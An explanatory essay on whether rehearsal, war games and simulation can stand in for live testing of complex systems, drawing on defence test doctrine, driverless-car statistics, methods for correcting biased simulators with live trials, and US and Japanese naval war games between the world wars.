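# Can rehearsal and simulation replace live testing of complex systems?

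## Rehearsal, simulation and live testing defined

Armies, engineering firms and AI developers try out new systems and plans before they depend on them. The most direct trial is a live test, in which the real system runs with its real operators, in the environment where they will use it or one physically similar to it. For example, a crew fires a missile on a range, or a driverless car goes out on public roads. Live tests are expensive, take time and can injure people, and some are impossible because they would need a real enemy to take part. People therefore propose replacing all or most of a live test with planning, rehearsal and simulation. Whoever approves the system's release then has to decide how far to trust that preparation.

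Proposals to replace live testing with simulation are common and often reasonable. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) describes simulation as ordinary practice where a live test of a whole capability would be unsafe, infeasible or prohibitively expensive. It adds that a model can only approximate the real system, however much a programme spends on it. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) warns that uncritical use of simulation can send an unreliable weapon into full production or hold back a good one.

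### Plans, rehearsals and war games

A rehearsal is practice of a planned operation by the people or systems that will carry it out. The US Army's *FM 1-02.1*, a dictionary of military terms, defines it as a session in which a commander and staff, or a unit, practise "expected actions" to perform better later. A rehearsal shows whether people know their parts and whether the timing works, but the enemy's actions in it are the ones the planners expect.

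Some rehearsals can be done at a table, such as the US Army technique of working through an operation on a map, a sketch map or a model of the terrain. A full dress rehearsal is more elaborate and comes close to a live test, but without the opponent. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) describes it as a field exercise at a site with a similar layout, where every member of the unit performs the real tasks on the real timeline. Organisers can add complications so that the unit also practises its alternate plans.

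A war game is a simulated conflict in which human players make the decisions for opposing sides. Official definitions differ. NATO's dictionary definition covers any simulation of a military operation that follows set rules and procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) sets that wording aside because it leaves out the players, whose decisions drive the game. NATO's own wargaming handbook, however, lists players making decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback as the key elements. A Canadian explainer, Defence Stories' *Wargaming* (2023), excludes any activity by actual military forces, whereas the UK handbook counts the US Navy's fleet exercises between the world wars as "live wargames". Either usage works as long as the reader knows whether real forces took part.

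The UK Ministry of Defence also warns against confusing a war game with the computer model it may use. The model might calculate the losses after each move, but people choose the moves. An analyst can quickly rerun a model with small variations, whereas a game that needs a room full of officers is hard to repeat. In a game, though, a player may try something the designers had not thought of.

### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

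A model is a representation of a system, often mathematical, that people use to predict how the system would perform. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the US Department of Defense's current instruction on operational testing, defines simulation as a method for implementing a model over time, which in the broadest sense includes exercises and war games. For comparison with live testing, it is more useful to define a simulation narrowly, as a run in which a model stands in for at least one part of the system or its surroundings.

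Defence organisations sort simulations by asking whether the people are real and whether the equipment is real.

| Name | People | Equipment | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live | Real | Real | Two tank units exercise against each other while sensors score simulated shots |
| Virtual | Real | Simulated | A pilot trains in a flight simulator |
| Constructive | Simulated | Simulated | A computer plays out a battle between two fleets |
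| No agreed name | Simulated | Real | Software drives a real car |

*DoD 5000.59-M* (1998), a US Department of Defense glossary of simulation terms, says that the scheme's categories have no clear division between them, because human participation and realism of equipment both vary by degree. It also notes that the scheme has no category for simulated people working real equipment, such as "smart vehicles". Usage also varies. The National Research Council panel, writing in the same year, applied "virtual" to tests that feed artificial signals to a complete prototype, and did not mention a human operator.

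### From computer model to live test

Engineers use a finer scale, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) sets out in a survey of 235 studies. In model-in-the-loop testing of a car's automatic emergency brake, the braking logic and the road are both computational models. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual driving software against a simulated road. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, such as the control computer that will go into the car, and feeds it simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a whole car moves, perhaps on an empty track, while a computer inserts a virtual pedestrian into its sensor data. A live test then puts a real car in real traffic.

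Each step replaces a model with the real thing and can expose faults that the step before could not, such as a control computer that reacts too slowly. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the labels do not specify which parts are real, so the survey records six parts separately: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's own position, the steering and brakes, and the control computer with its software. Most of these tests happen in a partly modelled environment, which mixes real parts with modelled ones.

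A test with more real parts is not necessarily more realistic. A toy-sized car has real sensors and motors, but a full-sized car may behave differently. Camera footage recorded on real roads does not change if the software brakes during a replay, whereas in a closed-loop simulation the braking changes the simulated camera images that follow.

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated run and in the corresponding real one. A simulator that is less demanding than the real world hides failures and creates false confidence. One that is more demanding, or unrealistic in some other way, produces false alarms, and engineers spend weeks fixing faults that exist only in the simulator. Fidelity is narrower and describes how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the real system. A driving simulator, for example, can have high fidelity for tyre grip and low fidelity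 for pedestrians.

Validation means comparing a model's outputs with real observations to judge whether the model is good enough for a stated use. Accreditation is official approval to use the model for that purpose. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) states that a model may be valid under only some conditions, and it prohibits officials from accrediting a model for conditions that the validation has not covered.

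Live tests are not fully realistic either. The National Research Council panel thought a perfectly realistic test was nearly always impossible, and asked testers only to make sure that the missing realism does not undermine the evaluation. Official terms can also mislead, because the US Department of Defense counts a trial of a single physical component on its own as "live testing". Its "operational testing", which is defined in law, is closer to a full live test because it requires typical military users and realistic combat conditions.

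### What makes a system complex

Some questions hardly need a live test. The National Research Council panel gave the example of how quickly a crew can unload a cargo plane, which arguably doesn't depend critically on the typical user's habits. Complex systems are harder, for reasons that often occur together.

The parts of a complex system interact. The panel looked at RAPTOR, a program that estimates a system's reliability from that of its components. The panel's impression was that RAPTOR would be useful only if operational experience had already given good figures for each component and the components failed independently. Two pumps that draw fuel through one filter do not fail independently, because a clogged filter can stop both.

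People operate complex systems. The panel listed test results for the launch unit of the Javelin, an anti-tank missile. In one laboratory test without soldiers, the unit averaged 482 hours between failures serious enough to count against a mission. In the initial operational test, with typical handling by troops, it averaged 32 hours. The panel took this as evidence of what testers miss when they leave out the user. The other three tests without soldiers gave 63, 189 and 89 hours, so something besides handling also affected the results. Still, the two lowest results, 50 and 32 hours, both came from tests with troops.

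Many complex systems also work in an open environment, such as a public road, where designers cannot list everything in advance. Some face an opponent who studies them and adapts, which is why military planners put a person in charge of the other side in a war game.

### Four sources of surprise

A system that did well in preparation may fail in use because a known quantity was given the wrong value, as when a family allows forty minutes for a drive to the airport that takes seventy. Simulation handles this fairly well if the modellers try a range of values. Extra runs at a single value are no substitute. The US Department of Defense distinguishes random error, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic error, which does not. A thousand simulated drives at the wrong speed would give a very precise but wrong arrival time. Where the problem is ignorance, as with the performance of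 a foreign weapon that nobody has examined, the remedy in the department's guidebook is to collect data under new conditions.

A factor that nobody modelled is a worse problem, because varying the simulation's inputs cannot show its effect. For example, a couple might hire a wedding tent that can withstand wind and rain, but it will not keep out the smell if the farmer next door spreads manure that morning. Modellers usually build a simulation before anyone has much experience of using the system, so they work from similar systems, older components and early tests. For this reason, the National Research Council panel concluded that a simulation often cannot reveal failures that occur only in real operation.

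An opponent or user may also change behaviour in response to the system. For example, a town closes one street to through traffic, and drivers cut through the next one. A model with fixed traffic flows will not predict that. A person playing the opponent can adapt in a war game, but only in ways that person thinks of. A live test in which friendly troops play the enemy has the same weakness.

The last source is a shared assumption, one built into both the system and its simulator. If it is false, the simulator cannot expose it, just as a pupil who learns a wrong date from a misprinted textbook gets full marks when checking it against the answers in the same book. The false assumption may concern a value, a missing factor or an opponent. The National Research Council panel saw this danger in validating a model by its agreement with experts or other models, since all of them may rest on the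 same unverified assumptions. As one safeguard, US Department of Defense rules ban validating a model with the data used to build, fit or train it. The ban helps less if the new data come from the same narrow conditions. A live test can expose the false assumption, but only if conditions on the day contradict it.

### Full and partial replacement

Full replacement means releasing a system after rehearsal and simulation, with no live test. Partial replacement means using simulation to replace some live tests but not all. People often argue for one kind of replacement with evidence that supports only the other.

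Under partial replacement, testers still use live results to correct the model. The US Department of Defense asks its programmes to predict the result of a live test, run the test, refine the model, and repeat. The simulation can also show how best to use the few live tests that remain. If the simulated results change sharply with one input, such as temperature, testers should collect real data on it, and they can collect less on inputs that barely matter.

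Full replacement leaves no live test of the finished system to correct the model, so the case for it must rest on earlier evidence, such as live data from similar systems or established physical law, which can be enough for some purposes. Under the same rules, analysts may use physical law to extend live results to untested conditions if they state the limitations and quantify the uncertainty. A lack of live data may also rule out accreditation altogether under these rules.

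The case for simulation is strongest when live testing is impossible, either because testers cannot obtain the threat or because the battle would be too large or dangerous to stage. Without a model, testers would have very little evidence in these cases. The argument from cost is weaker. The National Research Council panel wanted it backed by calculations, because testers may learn more from a few extra live runs than from a great many model runs. The panel held that simulation is not a substitute for operational testing, but it saw promise in using a small number of live exercises to calibrate a simulation, and in simulating large groups of systems when people already understand how the individual systems interact.

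Developers who cannot run a convincing live test before release sometimes use staged release. They give the new system to a small share of its users or sites first and widen the release if no harm appears. This provides evidence from live use but puts the early users at risk.

### Four uses of test results

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what the decision-maker wants to use it for. The National Research Council panel observed that simulations need stricter validation for designing tests than for training, and stricter still for evaluating test results. Evaluation itself includes several tasks that vary widely in difficulty.

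Finding failures is the least demanding use of a simulator. If an emergency brake misses a pedestrian in simulation, engineers can look for the cause and try to reproduce the failure on a real car. The simulator does not have to get the frequency of such events right, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent investigating it. A rough simulator that runs a million unusual situations overnight may therefore be more useful for this than a more accurate one that runs ten. But a simulation that finds no failures is little evidence that the real system has none.

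Comparing versions requires more of a simulator, though still not accurate absolute numbers. Suppose a simulator gives tyres too much grip. Two versions of the braking software will both stop the car in too short a distance, but the one that stops shorter in simulation will probably stop shorter on the road. This inference can fail when the versions differ in the respect that the simulator gets wrong, for instance if one brakes so hard that it depends on the extra grip. Results can also vary between simulators, as they did in studies of the same driver-assistance system cited by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

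A pass-or-fail decision needs absolute accuracy, at least near the threshold. If cars must stop within 40 metres and the simulator is wrong by up to 3 metres, a simulated stop of 25 metres shows that the car passes, but one of 39 metres does not. Evaluators also need a sound way to measure the simulator's error. The National Research Council panel described a case in which US Air Force testers lacked one. Their simulation predicted which parts of a tank the new sensor-fuzed weapon would damage. They checked whether it had rated the parts that were actually damaged as likely to be damaged, but they did not check the undamaged parts, so a simulation that predicted damage to every part would have scored well.

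Estimating a failure rate is the most demanding use, and the one where simulation tempts people most, since rare failures can take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to measure. The rate over all situations is a weighted sum,

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where each w is the share of trips on which a situation occurs and each f is the chance that the system fails in it. A simulator can supply the f values if its fidelity is high enough. The w values have to come from the world. Any situation that the modellers left out has no term in the sum. If one trip in 10,000 meets such a situation and the system fails half the time when it does, the true rate is at least one failure in 20,000 trips, even if a billion simulated trips have passed without a fault.

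## How much testing a safety claim needs, in theory

Statistics sets a minimum on the number of trials behind any claim that a system rarely fails. Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n successes and no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became implausible. Testers usually put the line at 5 percent:

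(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. A hundred clean trials therefore support a claim of "at most 3 percent" and nothing stronger. To claim a failure rate of at most 1 in N, the tester needs about 3N clean trials. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs nearly 60 percent more trials to make the same claim. The rule applies to any kind of trial, including old conversations that an AI developer replays through a new model.

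### A billion hours and 275 million miles

The best-known target in safety engineering is civil aviation's requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defended the number as reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They thought the requirement's exemption for software faults was unjustifiable. By the rule of three, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure to support the claim. That would take about 340,000 years of continuous running with one copy of the system, or 340 years with a thousand copies.

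In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA used an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails once in ten billion hours on average. Seeing one failure would take 1.1 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

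Other ways of reasoning about the same evidence do not much reduce the testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure, so even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours of testing. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours but will test for only a thousand must already more or less believe that the system will run for a million hours without failure.

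Developers also fix faults as they find them, and Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the resulting improvement, using fault records from an experimental program. The program's failure rate fell steeply with each repair and on that trend would reach their target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third fault would take about 340,000 years of running. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule that out was another long run without failure.

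A good track record adds some confidence, though less than developers tend to claim. If a development method has met its target in all n past projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the probability that it will do so again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the new product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

For road vehicles the standard calculation is by Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, counting all motor vehicles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes

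3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of only bounding it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The numbers are far smaller for commoner outcomes. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million clean miles are enough.

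Waymo, which runs robotaxis in US cities, has now driven almost that far without drivers, though only by putting the cars into service. It lists about 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The record includes at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle, according to a Tucson news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one is included, and one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The mileage is already informative about serious injuries. Waymo counts 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious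 injury or worse than its human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes.

The RAND calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as Strigini points out in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But developers change driving software often. Strictly, each update restarts the count of miles unless someone can show that the old miles still apply.

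This arithmetic is the best argument for simulation. Live testing alone cannot reach such numbers before release, and waiting for them would keep useful systems off the road for decades. Ten thousand copies of a driving simulator, running no faster than real traffic, cover 275 million miles in about 46 days, and they can do it again after every software update. Butler and Finelli were less pessimistic about testing systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target rate drops to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it drops to 16 days. They did not think this helped with flight controls, which take in ten or more inputs a second, and they warned that checking whether each answer is correct may take much longer than producing it. Kalra and Paddock also concluded that developers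 need methods other than test-driving, though they expected some uncertainty to remain.

### Why a million simulated runs can give the wrong answer

The rule of three bounds the failure rate under the conditions of the trials. If the trials are simulated, it bounds the failure rate in the simulator.

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses, and half of those failures are caused by a condition the modellers left out, such as low sun on a wet road. If the simulator is otherwise perfect, the simulated failure rate is 1 in 2,000, and more runs bring the estimate closer to that wrong figure.

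| Simulated runs | Failures expected | 95 percent interval, failures per 1,000 uses | Includes the true rate of 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.16 to 1.17 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.46 to 0.54 | No |
| 100,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.496 to 0.504 | No |

The smallest simulation gives the most honest answer, because its interval is wide enough to include the truth. The average squared error of an estimate is the sum of two parts:

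error² = bias² + variance

More runs reduce the variance but not the bias. In this example, the variance and the squared bias are equal at 2,000 runs, and beyond that most of the squared error comes from bias.

A modest live test might not expose the error either. Suppose testers run 10,000 live trials and reject the simulator if they see ten or more failures. They would expect five failures if the simulator were right, and ten if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. At that true rate, they would have only a slightly better than even chance of catching the mistake.

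Large numbers of simulation runs are still useful. In *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation*, Miller (2023) recommends spreading them evenly over the whole range of conditions and fitting a simple statistical model to the results. One demonstration used 300 simulated throws of a paper aeroplane at different speeds and angles. It revealed ridges and peaks in the flight distance that a conventional test plan would have missed, because such a plan uses only a few settings per factor. Engineers can check the fitted model for implausible predictions, but it describes the simulator's behaviour, so they still need live data to validate the simulator.

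### Correcting many simulated runs with a few live ones

Testers can combine a few live trials with many simulated ones, even if the simulation is biased. They can run some situations both live and in simulation, then use the paired results to correct the remaining simulated results.

Say a delivery robot succeeds in 80 percent of 10,000 simulated deliveries. Testers pick 100 of these at random and repeat them live. In those 100, the robot succeeds 82 percent of the time in simulation and 74 percent in reality. The simulator overstates the success rate by about 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72 percent. This is below the live figure of 74 percent because the 100 deliveries happened to be slightly easier than average, which the testers can tell only from the simulated results.

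Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. An older relative, the method of control variates, adds a weight β:

estimate = live average + β × (simulated average over all runs − simulated average over the paired runs)

With β = 1 this gives the 72 percent above, and with β = 0 the tester ignores the simulator. As long as the live trials are a random sample of the situations that matter, the estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, though a bad simulator makes it less precise.

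How much precision a good one adds depends on r, the correlation between simulated and live results in the pairs. It is 1 when the live results follow the simulated ones in an exact straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A simulator that overstates every score by the same 8 points has r = 1 and is a perfect guide once testers have measured the offset. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of the estimate for the best choice of β:

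variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − r² × k/(k + n))

Here n is the number of paired trials, k is the number of extra simulated runs, and σ² is the variance of a single live result. With live trials alone, the variance would be σ²/n. As k grows, the factor on the right falls toward a limit of 1 − r².

| Correlation r | Variance factor 1 − r² | Live trials that 100 paired trials can replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
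| 0.3 | 0.91 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | about 5,000 |

A mediocre simulator therefore helps very little here, even with unlimited computing. Halving the number of live trials requires a correlation of about 0.71, and large reductions require one above 0.9.

Some simulators reach that level. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company Nvidia, compared real drives with versions that an in-house simulator reconstructed from the recordings. For both how close the car came to other vehicles and how well it kept to the centre of its lane, r was above 0.9. For the closest distance at intersections, 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulated ones gave as tight an estimate as 807 real drives would have. The same method gained almost nothing for a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, where r was 0.07 over 200 paired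 trials. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised r to 0.62, but with those 50 live trials used for training, the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6 percent.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and puts them on a plate or in a box. The team scored each attempt between 0 and 1 by how far the robot got. With 60 objects tested both live and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, r averaged 0.72 and the method saved just over 25 percent of the live trials. The formula's ideal saving at that correlation is about half. The difference probably comes from the team's fixed weight of β = 1 and their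 use of intervals that stay valid for small samples. They had reason to be cautious, because in a check where one simulator stood in for reality, intervals from the control-variate method tended to miss the true value more often than they should, and adding simulated runs could make this worse.

In their second robot program, r depended heavily on which starting positions were tested. With four positions, r was 0.59 and the method reduced the live trials needed by about 20 percent. When they dropped the hardest position and kept the same robot, simulator and objects, r fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulator had apparently reproduced the difference in difficulty between that position and the others, but it could not predict which attempts from the easier positions would go badly. So a correlation measured on one mix of situations may not hold for another. In the four-position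 test, they also raised the number of extra simulated runs to 50,000, but the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000.

This work is recent, and its applications are still small. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes the same scheme for delicate manipulation tasks, using a simulator that builds each scene from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the real one.

### When failures are rare

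All of these studies estimate the average of something that can be measured in every trial, such as a distance or a score, so a few dozen pairs are enough for a rough estimate of r. But safety cases usually depend on events that occur in very few trials.

The correlation depends on the real system as well as the simulator, so testers can learn it only from live trials. If the system fails once in 1,000 uses, 100 live trials have a 90 percent chance of producing no failures. Every live result is then the same, and the correlation is undefined. To see about 30 live failures, testers would need some 30,000 live trials. Those trials alone would give the failure rate to within about 36 percent, so the method would avoid little of the live testing it was meant to replace.

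Suppose the simulator that left out low sun on wet roads reproduces half of the live failures and misses the rest, and that every failure it produces also happens live. Its correlation with reality, r, is then about 0.71 and r² is 0.5, so it can at best halve the live testing. Testers who had not yet encountered the missing condition would measure a higher r and expect a larger reduction.

One way around the problem is to measure something more frequent that stands in for failure. Luo and colleagues used closest distance, but showing how near misses relate to deaths still requires data on deaths. They say that their method addresses average performance and that rare, severe outcomes need separate work. They also assume that the recorded drives are a random sample of driving, but companies tend to collect the interesting and dangerous cases.

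Importance sampling makes use of that tendency. The tester deliberately runs the dangerous situations too often and then corrects for it by giving each result a weight:

weight = (how often the situation occurs in reality) / (how often it occurs in the test)

For example, suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the braking system fails in one of every 100 such cases. The failure rate is one in a million trips. A simulator that copies ordinary traffic needs 100 million trips to produce about 100 failures. If the tester puts a cut-in into every second run, 20,000 runs contain 10,000 cut-ins and again about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2) = 1/5,000, and the estimate is

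100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1 in a million

with 5,000 times fewer runs. This is a real gain, and it makes calculations possible that no amount of ordinary sampling would.

The estimate depends on three things. The tester must know how often cut-ins really happen. If they happen on one trip in 2,000, the estimate is too low by a factor of five, and the calculated margin of error doesn't reflect the mistake. The simulator must also correctly model how the brakes respond after a cut-in. Finally, as with any simulated failure rate, the tester must have included every situation that matters. Badithela and colleagues mention an earlier use of importance sampling to assess a self-driving system, but they consider real-world evaluation the standard because the real distribution of environments is so hard to model. Staging the cut-ins on a test track would remove the doubt about the brakes, but not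 about how often cut-ins happen.

### Whether anyone can verify a model of an open system

Live trials can correct a simulator for the kinds of situation that testers sample. How far to trust it in other situations is an older dispute. The classic sceptical argument is in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette and the hydrologist Kenneth Belitz. They argued that a model can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only in a closed system, such as a piece of formal logic, where all the premises are given. A model of groundwater beneath a waste site describes an open system. Nobody can measure the rock everywhere, so modellers fill the gaps with estimates and assumptions.

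If the model then predicts the water level in a well correctly, two errors may have cancelled out, or a quite different model may fit the same measurements. If the prediction is wrong, the modellers know that at least one of their many assumptions is at fault, but not which. Agreement with observations can therefore only partly confirm a model. More matches, and more varied ones, give better reason to rely on it but never prove it correct.

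An engineer can accept all of this and still use models. Newton's laws are false for objects moving at close to the speed of light, but they work for designing bridges. A model needs to be accurate enough for its stated use, which is also the idea behind official accreditation. The National Research Council panel took this view. It wanted modellers to agree beforehand how closely a model must match field results, and to work out how much the model's output varies when its inputs vary by their normal amounts. A live result outside that range points to a fault in the model itself and not just to uncertain inputs.

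The engineers' position seems right as far as it goes. The sceptical argument alone is not a reason to prefer live tests, since it applies to them too: a thousand safe landings do not prove that the next will be safe. The reason to prefer a live trial is that it includes the conditions present on the day, even those nobody thought to list.

The engineers' position is weaker outside the range where they have compared the model with reality. In physical engineering, they can often extend that range safely, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, and a designer who is unsure can make the beam thicker. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this does not work for software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. Success at two settings is therefore weak evidence of success at the settings in between. They added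 that nobody knew how to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Mathematical proof does not solve the problem either, because a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For software, the "stated use" has to stay close to the conditions that testers have sampled, and the sceptics' warning applies almost in full to anything beyond them.

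Shared assumptions are even harder to detect, because a model can pass every comparison within its range and still contain one. They would be less of a concern if the people who build the system and the people who build the simulator tended to make different mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from redundant software, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer compares their outputs and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. The same probably applies to design and simulation teams, since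 if one team fails to foresee a condition, the other is likely to miss it too.

Butler and Finelli also worked out how long such an error could stay hidden. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two given versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the real figure is once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the testers, still assuming independence, will estimate a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one. Butler and Finelli thought builders of life-critical software could only accept reliability targets low enough to test or stop expecting experiments to quantify the risk.

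## War games and plans compared with the wars that followed

War games, and the plans that come out of them, have to be judged against the wars that followed. Statistics cannot settle how far to trust a game, because its results depend on what the players choose. Almost every discussion of the subject quotes two sayings by soldiers, usually without their context.

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, wrote in 1871 that no plan of operations "extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main army. In the translation on the quotation site WIST, he explains that a victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see past the first battle. The popular version, "no plan survives contact with the enemy", is a much stronger claim. Moltke was describing how far ahead one can plan, and his own staff planned mobilisation and railway movements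 in great detail.

Dwight Eisenhower said "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything" in a speech on 14 November 1957, according to the Eisenhower Presidential Library. He presented it as something he had heard long ago in the Army. In a 1950 letter quoted in Planet Planning's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), he had credited a milder version to an unnamed soldier. In the speech, he illustrated the point with a story about Army instructors who had used maps of Europe for their exercises, then switched to maps of Kansas and Pennsylvania, where an American army seemed more likely to fight. About two years later, it was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. The first maps had been right, according to an article in *Joint Force Quarterly 81*, but Eisenhower thought the officers' practice in planning mattered more than the plans. He said an emergency is by definition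 unexpected, so the first step is to throw out the old plans, but people who have never planned cannot start work intelligently.

Moltke was writing about prediction, while Eisenhower was talking about training. Anyone who skips a live test has to rely on prediction, so Eisenhower's praise of planning is no reason to trust an untested plan.

### The Naval War College's war with Japan

The best case for war games comes from the US Naval War College. Between the world wars, its student officers repeatedly played out a war against Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, told an audience at the college in 1960 that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise", because so many people had played it in so many ways. His one exception was the kamikaze attacks towards the end.

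The broad course of the war supports him. *Military Transformation as a Competitive Systemic Process* (O'Neil, 2003), a study of the Japanese and American forces between the wars, describes the US Navy's eventual plan. The Navy would accept the early loss of the Philippines, seize island bases across the Pacific, land the army to retake the Philippines, defeat the Japanese fleet and blockade Japan. That is close to what happened. A Hoover Institution essay credits the games with pushing the Navy towards aircraft carriers and amphibious assault, both of which the campaign needed.

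The games were less reliable guides to the fighting itself. Officers in both navies generally expected battleships to decide a major fleet battle, but Japan's two giant battleships, *Yamato* and *Musashi*, hardly fought before American carrier aircraft sank them. Off Savo Island in August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied cruisers in a night attack, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the war held no surprises.

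O'Neil, drawing on earlier studies of the games, explains some of these errors. The college often had poor data on how well sensors and weapons worked. A turn in a tactical game represented three minutes of battle, but umpires could take far longer to work out the result, so players had more time to think than a real captain would. The staff could prepare only a limited number of new scenarios, and they chose ones that matched their existing ideas about naval war.

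Nimitz's remark is also weaker evidence than it seems. If hundreds of officers play a war in every way they can think of, one of the games will probably resemble whatever happens later. That is useful preparation, but nobody could have known before the war which game would match it.

The Hoover Institution essay instead finds the games' value in the officers they educated. Navy leaders in Washington often ignored the results, but the students had a good deal of freedom to question assumptions and rules, and many first thought seriously about aircraft and submarines during a game. Vlahos (1980), in *The Blue Sword*, similarly treated the game as a ritual in which officers learned the parts they expected to play in a future war. Some evidence for this view dates from before anyone knew the outcome. On 2 December 1941, five days before Pearl Harbor, Nimitz told the college's students that the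 Navy should expand its schools however badly it needed officers at sea.

### What Japan and the United States learned before 1941

O'Neil compared war games with the other ways the two countries' forces could learn, including technical tests, large exercises and combat. Each had serious weaknesses.

Technical testing was generally poor, and some equipment was not tested at all, a problem that US submariners later encountered with their Mark 14 torpedo. Poor testing also makes war games less reliable, because umpires need to know how often a weapon hits. The Japanese navy expected at least 10 percent of the torpedoes in a long-range mass attack to hit. Worries about secrecy, and probably cost, discouraged realistic trials at long range, and O'Neil concludes that the actual hit rate would have been far below 10 percent.

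The US Navy's exercises at sea, called fleet problems, did much to develop aircraft carriers and the tactics for using them. But the ships were not really shooting at each other, so umpires had to judge hits and damage on the spot. Their judgments depended partly on their own experience and their branch's interests, and on figures as uncertain as Newport's. Commanders then issued lessons without carefully reconstructing what had happened. O'Neil thought this produced some bias towards self-fulfilling prophecy.

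Exercises with real ships still revealed problems that planners had missed. The Japanese navy intended its submarines to track the American fleet and wear it down as it crossed the Pacific. It did not begin testing this plan in exercises until 1938, and they showed serious flaws too late for the navy to work out a good alternative. O'Neil used this example to argue for more modelling. He thought scientific analysis could have exposed the flaws early, and that it was by far the fastest and cheapest way to get feedback on the problems it suited.

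A comparison between real machines can also rest on a shared assumption. The US Army Air Corps believed its B-17 bomber would get through to its targets, partly because the Air Corps' best fighters could hardly intercept it. But the Air Corps had put little effort into fighters because it believed in bombers.

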